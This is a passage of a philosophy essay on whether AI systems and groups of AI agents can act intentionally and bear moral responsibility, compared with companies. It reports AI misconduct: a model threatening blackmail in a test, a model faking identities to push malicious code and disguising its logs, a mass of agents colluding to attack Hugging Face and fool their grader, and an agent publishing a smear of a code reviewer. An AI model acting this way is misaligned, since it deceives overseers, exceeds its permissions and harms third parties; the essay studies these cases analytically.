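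The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were also active in the blackmail test. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. This suggests that how the model represented its situation affected what it did, which is what the functional account requires of an agent's beliefs. We learn less from it about the model's goals. To learn whether Opus 4.6 was aiming at a false score, we would want to know what it does if the file is locked. If it looks for another way to falsify the score and stops once it succeeds, it seems much more appropriate to call this an intention.

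The best evidence of something like a plan comes from poetry. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the pattern for the rhyme word is already active at the start of the line, and replacing it with another changes the whole line. The rhyme word works like a very small Bratman plan, since the rest of the line has to fit it. A plan like Gulf's, to honour the cartel for five years, would have to last much longer. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation leaves no trace in the model's long-term connections, so the model alone can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

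Anthropic was testing its own product, which is reason for some caution. But the commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on another model.

### Deliberate acts and stray acts

Anthropic claims that we can now distinguish the decisions Claude made deliberately from those that happened automatically. This distinction doesn't supply the test for the AI assistant's stray acts that is missing from the table, because whether an act was deliberate doesn't determine whose act it was. The shop assistant at Tesco may have filled the shelf without thinking about it, and on French's account filling it was still Tesco's act. X may have thought very carefully before taking his bribe, but taking it was his own act and not Gulf's.

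A case that Fourie takes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute shows why we need a test. During cybersecurity testing, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

If an act is the system's own only when it fits the developer's stated policy, this act was presumably a stray one, which seems absurd given how much effort the system put into it. If the system's real policy is whatever it tends to do, almost everything it does is its own act, except what results from hardware faults or tampering by outsiders. Danley raised the same difficulty for companies, but a company's members can mark out its stray acts by enforcing standards on one another, and the model has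 no members to do this.

The closest substitute for a recognition rule is probably the self-monitoring that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes. The pattern for "but" became active when researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer in a way that went against its usual preferences, and the pattern for "fictional" became active when Claude played another character. If such patterns regularly led the model to correct or disown what it had written, they would partly function as a recognition rule. For now, they may only reflect the model's training text, in which people often write "but" after something they disagree with.

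### Borrowing somebody else's mind

The identification principle would let us ignore what happens inside the model and attribute to the system the state of mind of a suitable person, such as the developer or the user.

Suppose the shop's owner instructs the assistant to tell customers, falsely, that the law doesn't entitle them to refunds. The deception is his, and perhaps his company's. Attributing his intention to the assistant would let us say that it deceived the customers on purpose, but he could have deceived them just as well with a printed notice, and nobody would attribute his intention to the notice. Keshet likewise concludes that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

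A director holds an office in the company, whereas the shop's owner only uses the assistant. The owner's case therefore differs from that of a director, whose crime the identification principle attributes to the company even though the director is guilty too. Attribution to a company also has a practical purpose, because the company has its own money and will still exist after the director leaves.

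It's also unclear whose mind we should attribute to the assistant. The developer may want it to be honest, the owner may want it to save money, and a customer may want £50 for a vase that never broke. If the customer tricks the assistant into paying her, she has defrauded the shop, and it would be very odd to attribute her dishonesty to the assistant and say that it defrauded the shop too. A company's constitution and its board's delegations help identify the person whose mind counts as the company's, but the assistant has nothing like them.

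When nobody intended what the system did, there is no intention to attribute. As far as we know, nobody wanted Mythos 5 to create fake identities. We therefore get no answer from the principle in the cases where we most want one. When somebody did intend the result, applying it adds nothing to what we already knew about that person.

Fourie's distinction between legal and moral agency offers another approach to such cases. A legal agent, in his sense, can create, change or end rights and duties through its actions, even unintentional ones. He suggests that we might one day recognise some legal agency in very capable AI systems when we can't trace what they did to a particular human decision. This agency would supplement the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. A legislature could therefore make the refund assistant a legal agent without deciding whether the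 assistant intends anything, but it would have to decide how an assistant with no money could pay for the harm it does.

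## Groups of AI agents as decision structures

The refund assistant has no members whose acts a decision structure could combine, but the shop could divide the assistant's work among several AI agents. For example, one agent could read each complaint and propose a refund, a second could check whether the shop's terms cover the case, and a third could look for signs of fraud. A coordinating agent would grant the refund only if the second and third agents both approved.

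This arrangement has roles, and its approval rule is closer to French's recognition rules than the £50 limit was. If the first agent writes "refund £40" before the checkers reply, it has only made a proposal. The system hasn't decided anything, just as Gulf's executives decide nothing for Gulf by voting over dinner. The system can also reach a decision that neither checker favours. Suppose the agent that checks the terms finds that they cover a broken vase but suspects fraud, while the agent that checks for fraud finds none but thinks the terms exclude vases. Each has authority only over its own question, so both approve, and the customer gets a refund that each would have refused if it had decided alone. This is a version of the discursive dilemma, which requires several members with opinions of their own.

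### What the members must contribute

French's licence to redescribe members' acts as corporate acts covers only acts that are already intentional. A checker agent's approval resembles an executive's vote, but the licence covers it only if the checker approves intentionally. If it doesn't, we can still ask whether the whole group is a functional agent. But we could ask the same about a single model, so having members would no longer help show that the group acts intentionally.

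If the checkers intend things only in the thin sense that Danley's chess computer does, it is hard to see how combining their approvals could produce a richer kind of intention.

It also matters who makes and enforces the rules. In the shop, a programmer wrote the approval rule, and the coordinating agent may follow it only because it was instructed to. In that case the rule is the shop's, and French would probably treat the refund as the shop's act. A group of agents would more plausibly have its own decision structure if the agents had made the rules and enforced them on one another.

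### When a group behaves like one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test that avoids the question of what the members intend. They treat a group as a collective agent when doing so correctly predicts what the group will do, including what it would do if circumstances changed. Their definitions, put together, work like this:

1. Describe the group in a detailed model that includes each member, its options, its goal and its effects on the others.
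2. Write a simpler model with a single decision-maker in the members' place.
3. Choose a translation τ that turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a translation ω that does the same for changes we might make, such as altering a reward.
4. Check that the models agree. For every change *y* that ω covers, and also when we change nothing, the outcomes of the detailed model after *y*, translated by τ, must match the outcomes of the simple model after ω(*y*).
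5. Check that the single decision-maker is an agent, meaning that there is some goal for which its strategy is rational in every situation the model allows.

The last condition is too easy to meet on its own, because we could call a stone an agent that doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common design for learning systems, with two parts called the actor and the critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is to predict accurately. The actor's goal is to choose whatever the critic rates highest. Suppose action A brings a reward 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The critic predicts this, and the actor picks B. If we raise A's chance to 90%, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches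 to A. Neither part has the reward as its goal, but together they act exactly as a single agent seeking the reward would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every such change in their model. This case is clearer than that of Gulf's bribed executives, because the members' different goals reliably produce behaviour that fits the group's goal.

Sharing a goal, on the other hand, doesn't make two agents into one. Suppose two agents each choose left or right and both want the same total to be as high as possible:

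| | Second agent chooses left | Second agent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses left | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses right | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would pick right twice and get 2. But if both agents have settled on left, neither can improve the total by switching alone, so they may stay at 1. The test fails because the simple model predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two. The test succeeds if each agent chooses assuming the other will adapt to it.

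How well a group's decisions can be predicted by treating it as one agent depends on its decision procedure as well as its members. In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, five imaginary countries with 1,000 citizens in total chose how much to pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the results would stay the same. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6% when each country adopted its median vote, and by 95.0% when the procedure maximised its citizens' total welfare. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. The 95.0% reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the formula for a country's goal had the same form as the sum of its citizens' goals, so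 the model was bound to fit.

French could welcome this result, since the same citizens behave like one agent under one procedure but not under another. But a country with a permanent dictator would presumably also pass the test, and the agent we found would just be the dictator. So we can't use the test to tell whether a group's goal comes from its structure or from one powerful member.

It also has no equivalent of a recognition rule. Whoever builds the model decides which acts belong to the group, and if a post-room clerk signs a contract without authority, the model merely makes a bad prediction. Velasquez, too, could accept everything the test establishes, because he allows us to attribute as-if intentions when they help us predict things. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to have captured everything philosophers mean by agency, but they prove that, under certain conditions, a group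 can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one of its members would change strategy when circumstances changed. Responding in this way doesn't require the members to intend anything.

### Copies that discuss a dilemma

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to groups of language models but don't report trying it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups. In each dilemma, harming one person would benefit more people. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable the harmful act was. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy gave its own rating in every round and a final one after reflecting privately. The researchers ran each trial three times.

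When in groups, the copies rated harmful acts as more acceptable. Across all the dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 36% higher (an estimated effect of 0.31). In "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to his death to save five others, the odds were about 81% higher (0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch. All six models showed the shift, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

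Keshmirian and colleagues say that the groups don't merely aggregate their members' individual judgements. That is true of the judgements the members reached alone, but the discussion changed their opinions, as jurors may persuade one another to convict, and the study measured the changed opinions. The ratings can therefore be explained without attributing a further opinion to the group. In the discursive dilemma, by contrast, the directors keep their opinions and the procedure produces a result that conflicts with them.

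So the experiment shows mutual influence but not a group attitude. Better evidence would come from a group that adopted a verdict by some rule and then stuck to it, for example by applying it to a later case after one of the copies had been replaced. Another sign would be copies defending a joint verdict in discussion but returning to their solo opinions in private. Mutual influence still matters in practice, since a developer who tests a model only on its own may misjudge what several copies will recommend together.

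### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the episode that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate tasks in a test of hacking ability and meant them to work alone. Many of the tasks could not be completed by the permitted method. Some agents discovered that they could leave one another messages, and about 1,200 came to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information about the program that would grade their work, so that they could trick it into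 passing them.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model. They were still separate members in the sense French needs, because they had different tasks, had read different messages and sometimes disagreed about what to do.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, far too few to read the records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. The written reasoning of the agents in the group is also imperfect evidence of why they acted. It seems safest to give most weight to cases in which a rule visibly changed what an agent did.

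### Roles, rules and a policy

The board had roles. Some agents handed out work, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments or took charge of a shared resource as its "owner". During the attack, agents specialised in different "lanes". These roles were not set out in an organisation chart, but Danley complained that such charts often misdescribe real companies.

The agents also developed rules, using words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to write. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. Another agent, which had a copy, considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at what an agent had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Elsewhere, an agent complained that somebody "reckless or malign"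 had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. These agents kept their rules in force much as Hart's officials do.

Most of these rules covered when an agent should leave something alone, but a recognition rule has to determine when the *group* has decided something. The closest thing to one was a request for "CONSENT or VETO", in which an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to get access. One agent vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent didn't send the email. But it isn't clear which agents could veto which proposals, or how long a proposer had to wait. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

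On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. They sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender may speak for the group. In the same way, the clerk's genuine signature doesn't commit Gulf to a cartel. One agent treated a signed message as authorisation to act, apparently without checking the signature. If the agents had agreed whose signature could authorise which decisions, they would have had a recognition rule.

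The board came closest to having a policy. Its larger projects aimed at a general way to fool the grading program, and the attack served that aim. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting access to the grading program or information about it. But each agent also wanted to pass its own test, and individuals can share an aim without their group having a policy, as when everyone in a burning theatre runs for the exit.

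The agents that gave up something for the others are better evidence. In the same sample, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several reasons). Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances and benefit only the others. One that had promised to do so wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. However, it already thought that its own task was probably lost, so it was risking little. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment called off its own attempt when it judged the danger to its task too great.

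Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents had created something he calls "the Board", distinct from the message board they wrote on. Its conventions and projects outlasted the agents that started them, and later agents treated them as reasons to act. But it had no unified procedure for making decisions, and he concludes that it was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

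That seems right, and French's theory explains why. The Board passes his test of surviving a change of members, and it had roles and some enforced standards. But nothing determined whether the Board had decided to attack Hugging Face or only several hundred agents had. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from the company's servers, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds switched to the new project. At least one refused, objecting that the activity was malicious. French's principle therefore doesn't make the attack the Board's own intentional act.

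The small team with the shared file has a stronger claim to be a group agent. It had an owner, a rule about who could write the file and an accepted way to depart from that rule, so it makes some sense to say that the team replaced the file. Strudler suspected that a large firm contains several group agents, none of which is the firm, and this may describe the message board better than it describes Volkswagen.

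The causal test might yield a different result, because it doesn't require a decision procedure. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would read the full record of their work to check how they had reached their answers. Suppose somebody had posted convincing proof on the board that it would not. If the agents had promptly dropped the attack and every other project that depended on the mistake, that would favour treating them as one agent with the goal of passing. If hundreds had carried on out of habit or curiosity, that would count against it. Nobody has run such an experiment, but the agents' duplicated work and conflicts over shared files suggest that treating them as a single decision-maker would often lead to wrong predictions.

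### A coordinator as directing mind

The identification principle doesn't require a group decision if one member's mind can count as the group's. The obvious candidate is an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big]. About ten hours after the main board began, it took over the notes of PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started it, which had the same task but less of its budget left. It then organised several of the large projects and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it, often through other agents.

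But PHASEONE[big] was not a primary coordinator of the attack. PHASEONE10841 had earlier asked the board for access to a dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents took up the search, and one of them made the discovery that drew in hundreds more. Agents called JAN183411 and LILY later assigned agents to the different lanes. PHASEONE[big] contributed some assignments, hoping for help with its own project, and seemed to lose interest when they led nowhere. Grinbaum concludes that PHASEONE[big] was "not the sovereign author of the collective project". He thinks the network of agents produced leadership as a function that different agents could perform at different times.

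The Canadian version of the identification principle allows several directing minds, each with its own field, so we might choose PHASEONE[big] for the research and JAN183411 for the attack. But a company assigns its managers their fields, whereas these agents had authority only to the extent that others did what they proposed. JAN183411 also became a coordinator after hundreds of agents had already joined, so its intentions can't explain why those agents joined.

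Early on 12 July, JAN183411 and many other agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. The attack then subsided. The group may have faltered because it lost its directing mind, but it had also lost many of its members, and the attack hadn't produced what the agents were looking for. The earlier handover is more informative. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the work continued under a new coordinator, much as Gulf's plans would remain in place after X retired.

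The identification principle would face a difficulty even with a perfect candidate. Its great advantage in the case of OLL was that Peter Kite undoubtedly had a mind, whatever we think about companies. We lose that advantage if we attribute PHASEONE[big]'s state of mind to the Board, because whether PHASEONE[big] has intentions is as controversial as whether the Board does.

Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient story in which two hundred angels and their leader swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. He suggests that people make sense of a gradual, scattered process by retelling it as a single founding act, and that they likewise look for a leader to blame. Newspapers soon described the agents as a "hive mind".

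The principle is easier to apply to a system that people have designed. The shop's instructions make one agent the coordinator, so we don't have to guess which agent is in charge of refunds. But when the system refunds a vase against both checkers' opinions, the coordinator may have no opinion about the vase. It has counted two approvals and applied the rule, so we have to look at the rule to explain the refund.

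## Could an AI system be morally responsible for its acts?

Even an AI system that acts intentionally might not be to blame for what it does, because blame requires more than intention. Undark (2026) describes a case that raises this problem. An AI agent offered code to Matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, and a man called Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then researched him and published an attack on its blog, portraying a routine technical review as prejudice and trying to shame him into accepting the code. The person who ran the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

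If a human contributor had written the post, Shambaugh could have resented it and demanded an apology. It is less clear that he has any reason to resent the agent.

### List's parallel with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that an AI system could in principle be responsible in the same way as a company. He thinks we have provisional reason to believe in whatever our best explanations require. Physicists need gravity to explain certain phenomena, and economists need to treat a firm as an agent with goals in order to explain what it does. Moen would deny this about firms, but List thinks it is also true of sophisticated AI systems. He also suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, anyone who blames a company already accepts that an AI system can be responsible.

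This last step needs more support. A company may be fit for blame only because of something its people contribute, such as their grasp of right and wrong. Calling the company an AI system doesn't show that a system without people could also be fit for blame.

List doesn't argue that AI systems must be responsible because somebody has to be. If a hurricane does enormous damage and nobody is to blame, we don't conclude that the hurricane is. He sets three conditions for responsibility, which he adapts from Pettit's:

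- Moral agency: the agent can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: the agent has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: the agent has the control it needs to choose between its options.

In 2021 List didn't claim that any existing AI system met these conditions. The agent that attacked Shambaugh plausibly had the knowledge, since it had researched him. Moral agency is harder to establish. Many language models can explain why it is wrong to smear somebody for rejecting your code, but the condition also requires an agent to act on such judgements. One smear doesn't show that the agent was unable to do so, because people also do things they know are wrong. We would need to know whether it usually drops plans that it judges to be wrong.

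List describes two ways to build a moral agent. Engineers can program moral rules into a system, which makes its compliance easier to verify, but nobody has managed to write the rules down adequately. Or they can train the system on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. This may capture human judgement better, but the system is harder to check in advance.

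The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* describes a hypothetical "Moral Decision Machine" as an extreme version of learning from examples. The machine has a database of human moral decisions spanning hundreds of years. In any situation, it finds a past one that matches in the relevant respects and does exactly what the person did then. The thesis argues that this machine responds to moral reasons well enough, but isn't responsible, because it depends on moral deference.

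That seems right about this machine. A hostage negotiator who copies a colleague's tactics is responsible for deciding to copy them, but the machine never decided to copy anyone. The same is less obviously true of a trained car, which has to extrapolate to situations nobody has judged. The car takes its standards from other people, but children do too, so that alone doesn't seem to rule out responsibility.

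### Free will without moral judgement

In a later paper, List defends the idea that an AI system could have the kind of control that responsibility requires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that a system has free will in a practically useful sense if we have good explanatory reasons to think that:

- it is an intentional agent;
- it has alternative possibilities to choose from;
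- its intentional states, such as its beliefs and goals, make the difference to what it does.

In reply to the objection that a computer follows its program and so never has more than one possibility, List argues that this depends on how we describe the computer. If we specify the state of every circuit, perhaps only one thing can happen next. But if we say only that an agent has read a rejection of its code and wants the code accepted, it might revise the code, complain politely or attack the reviewer. List thinks this less detailed description is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as in machines.

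List doesn't think that alternatives are enough for free will. This helps answer the worry that the alternatives appear only because the description leaves things out. "A coin is spinning in the air" also leaves two results open, though the coin has no choice, but we can explain its fall without treating it as an agent. List excludes chess computers and thermostats for the same reason. Whether he should include the agent that attacked Shambaugh depends on whether its goal of getting the code accepted made the difference. If it would have published the post even after Shambaugh had accepted the code, that goal doesn't explain the attack.

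List says that free will in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have it, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A person may also freely give a friend a drink without knowing it's poisoned. His argument therefore helps to show that the control condition is met, but not that the moral agency or knowledge conditions are.

### Values that somebody else installed

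Sceptics about robot responsibility usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and engineers reply that they will build robots that have it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by assuming a robot with every capacity that blame might require, including consciousness and critical reflection. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it got those capacities.

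The philosopher Alfred Mele tells a story about two philosophy teachers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but she has decided after years of reflection that many other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and whenever she reflects on her new life, she approves of it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

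Applied to robots, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if it is autonomous, which requires its values to be authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentically the agent's own if something else put it there and the agent's psychology prevents the agent from ever getting rid of it.
3. A robot needs some built-in goal, such as a reward function to maximise, or it would do nothing at all. It wouldn't even learn.
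4. Engineers install this goal, and the robot can't get rid of it.
5. Whatever the robot learns later, it learns under the guidance of this goal.
6. So the robot isn't responsible for acts that are rooted in the goal, however capable it is.

Beth is also a problem for List. She has goals, she could choose to go home early, and she stays late because she values philosophy, so she has free will on his account. She seems to meet his conditions for responsibility too, because they concern what an agent is like now, and Beth is now just like Ann.

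Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, repeat the argument and use it against a compromise suggested by some philosophers, that a person and a robot working together could form a responsible group in which the robot bears a share of the responsibility. They answer that if a robot can't be a moral agent at all, it can't be partly responsible either.

### Are companies exempt?

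People design companies too. The founders choose a company's purpose and write its first rules, so the argument might excuse companies as well as robots. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) accepts the argument for machines but argues that it does not apply to companies.

Courtenage distinguishes limiting what somebody can do from controlling what they want. Suppose X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that hurt Z. Y may still be to blame for hurting Z, if that is what Y wanted to do anyway. But if X planted the desire, Y isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is like planting a desire. Choosing at random wouldn't make the machine responsible, since its designers decided that it would choose that way. Nor would rewriting its own code, because it must use the standards they gave it to decide what to rewrite.

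A company has members, however, and its design doesn't determine what they want. If the directors of a mining company come to care about rivers, they can change its policies. Courtenage says that the company's will includes the free will of its members, so its founders manipulate it only partially. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total. A machine has developers and users but doesn't consist of them, so its will doesn't include their free will.

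This standard seems too strict for Beth. The brainwashers presumably left her memories, her talents and most of her beliefs alone, yet we would still excuse her if her new values led her to neglect a friend. Courtenage might answer that they had total control over the values that mattered. But then some companies may lose their exemption too, if their founders fixed a crucial policy in a charter that the directors cannot change.

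Hakli and Mäkelä also emphasise that a company depends on its members, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They say the members control the company's purpose and carry out all its acts, so the company is a subordinate agent, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible in its own right. Bhargava and Velasquez rely on the same idea when they compare a company to a man controlled by a neuroscientist. Courtenage has the stronger argument if the members' deliberations are the company's own way of deciding, as French believes, but not if they are something that outsiders do to the company.

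Even then, it is hard to see how the members' freedom explains a decision that none of them wanted, as in the premise-based recall, where every director opposed the company's decision. Courtenage can say that they were free to abandon the procedure but kept it. The exemption then depends on people who are able to step in, so it wouldn't cover a firm run entirely by AI systems, like the one Singer imagined.

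### Don't parents install values too?

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply that nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing, and that few people invent their own values. They accept that outside influences may determine what people are like, but say that the *kind* of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. He was able to give up the values his father gave him, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same.

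But the son didn't give up all his values at once. He presumably rejected his father's values because he found that he cared about the people he was killing, and he may never have chosen to care about people. Human babies also need some built-in motives to learn anything, and nobody can get rid of all of these later. Evolution, not an engineer, gave us these motives, but this difference can't help Hakli and Mäkelä, who say that the source of a compelled value needn't be an agent. If having one motive at the root of its behaviour that it can't get rid of is enough to excuse an agent, their argument seems to imply that everybody is excused.

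Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Suppose a couple choose an embryo whose genes make a kind temperament very likely, and their daughter grows up to be kind. She thinks about what she owes other people, sometimes changes her mind and occasionally behaves badly. Most of us would praise and blame her like anyone else. Her parents designed her in a sense, but they left her able to reconsider what they had given her, whereas the dean overrode what Beth had already worked out for herself.

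So we should ask whether training leaves an AI system able to reconsider its values. Hakli and Mäkelä picture a robot that pursues a reward function for as long as it operates. Today's language models don't fit this picture well. Developers may use rewards during training, but the model normally runs without them afterwards and needn't want them. Training can also involve reasons, as when Anthropic trained a model on its own reflections about its decisions.

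Other differences between training and upbringing are harder to dismiss. Parents have limited influence over a child, who also listens to friends, teachers and enemies, and they can't start again if they dislike the result. A developer who wants a model to have a particular character can test it, adjust it and repeat the process until it behaves as intended. Courtenage's comparison with manipulation is strongest here.

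A model that reaches a new moral conclusion in one conversation will usually start the next with its old values. The mercenary, by contrast, could become a peace activist because his doubts accumulated. If an agent keeps notes, it can write down a resolution and read it before each task, but the values from its training determine whether it follows that resolution.

This seems a better reason than the history of present systems for doubting that they are responsible for what they do, but it could stop applying. If a system could make lasting changes to its values when it found good reasons to, getting its first values from engineers wouldn't obviously excuse it. Courtenage would object that the system could judge those reasons only by standards that came from its design. But the soldier's son also had to judge his father's values by standards he got from somewhere.

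Courtenage concedes that a robot with a "weak" design might be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak the design would have to be. His example is a robot with only a very general goal, to make people happy by being happy itself, that has to learn from happy people how to do it. Generality seems the wrong measure of freedom, because a machine with one vague goal that it could never question would be less free than a machine with many detailed goals that it could revise.

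### Sanctions without a sting

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can't hold a machine responsible because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. In his view, it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we could at least conceivably reward or punish it. Courtenage replies that we punish companies, even though they have no conscious experience.

The comparison between companies and AI systems is weaker than it looks, because a company's shareholders and managers feel its punishment and can try to avoid another. If we fined the agent that attacked Shambaugh, somebody else would have to pay. The fine could compensate Shambaugh, but it would give the agent a reason to behave better only if the agent cared about money.

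A developer could make an agent care about punishment, for example by training it to avoid fines or being switched off. But as Schmitz and Bryson point out, an engineer could also remove whatever made it respond to the threat. An agent with a strong aversion to being switched off also has a motive to hide its mistakes. People have the same motive, but we didn't choose to give it to them, and it would be strange to make a machine more dangerous just so that punishment would work on it.

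In practice, the developer would probably retrain the agent. This looks more like repair than punishment, as when a carmaker replaces faulty brakes, because the developer would also retrain an agent whose mistake was completely innocent. Engineers do speak of "rewards" and "penalties" in training, but a penalty there is a number that a program uses to adjust the model, and the adjustment does not depend on the model disliking it. Retraining changes the model directly, whereas a fine works by giving a company a reason to change.

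If the agent were morally responsible, however, repair would be a disturbing way to treat it. Repair would rewrite the agent's values without its agreement, as the dean did to Beth, and few people think that courts should have human offenders brainwashed. So anyone who thinks that AI systems are fully responsible has to explain why we may retrain them at will. A sceptic doesn't have to explain this, because on the sceptic's view retraining an agent doesn't wrong it, just as replacing a car's brakes doesn't wrong the car.

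Shambaugh could also tell the agent that it had treated him badly, and why. Suppose that, because of what he said, it took the post down, apologised, and never attacked a reviewer again. Unlike punishment or repair, this would be close to what Pettit thinks blame is for, which is getting an agent to respond to a justified demand. The agent wouldn't need to feel bad, any more than a company does on Björnsson and Hess's account of corporate guilt. But it would have to remember the lesson, and Shambaugh would want some evidence that it wasn't just producing the sort of apology people like to read.

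### Quasi-responsibility

In 2006 Bernd Carsten Stahl proposed a position between the sceptics and the defenders of machine responsibility. He regards responsibility as something people ascribe for social purposes. He thinks we might ascribe "quasi-responsibility" to a computer when doing so serves those purposes, without first deciding whether the computer is an agent or a person.

For example, a website for software developers might record the attack on Shambaugh against the agent's account, bar the account until someone fixed the agent, and compensate him from a deposit. None of this requires the agent to have understood what it did. The rules would still warn other people about the agent and encourage its owner to supervise it.

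Such rules might work well, but they don't settle whether a machine can be morally responsible. Quasi-responsibility resembles Velasquez's as-if intentions, since neither requires a mind. Pettit also lets the usefulness of blame help determine who is fit for it, but he requires a target that can recognise a moral demand and respond to it. Quasi-responsibility could apply to a machine that can do neither. A sceptic about machine responsibility could therefore accept everything in Stahl's proposal except perhaps the name, which might encourage people to blame the machine and overlook its owner.

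### The people who build and run it

List doesn't want people to escape responsibility because a machine can be held responsible. He says people may be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. But he compares a sufficiently autonomous system to an adult, whose parents aren't normally responsible for their child's actions, so he thinks there may be harms for which the people involved don't bear enough responsibility.

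He proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine or warfare, only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Assets, guarantees or insurance would have to back either arrangement. Where it is unrealistic to make a system a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, so that its owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

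The two options solve different problems. Strict liability ensures that a victim gets paid, but as Garrett says about companies, having to pay isn't the same as being to blame. Building a system that is a moral agent might give us something to blame, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a developer had succeeded, because a system could learn to give excellent moral explanations that had no influence on what it did. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a kind of flight recorder for a system's internal states, which might help investigators compare its explanations with what happened. Developers should have to prove that their system is a moral agent, because they would benefit if it were held responsible instead of them.

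On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, developers can't shift any blame to the machine. If designing an agent is like manipulating one, the developer is in the dean's position, and we would blame the dean for what Beth's new values made her do. But the dean got what he wanted, while the developers of the agent that attacked Shambaugh presumably never wanted it to smear anyone. Hakli and Mäkelä admit that designers and users often lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Their view may therefore leave nobody responsible for some harms, although we could still blame people for releasing a machine they couldn't predict. Sparrow concluded from a similar difficulty that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. He thought it would be unfair to the victims if nobody were responsible, and unfair to the commanding officer if he had to answer for something he couldn't control.

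Courtenage doesn't say who is responsible when a machine isn't. His exception for weak designs has an awkward consequence, because the less precisely developers specify what a machine should do, the more likely the machine is to be responsible. We normally blame people more for releasing something powerful with vague instructions. Courtenage could avoid this result by saying that the machine's responsibility doesn't reduce the developers', as Pettit says of a company and its negligent employees.

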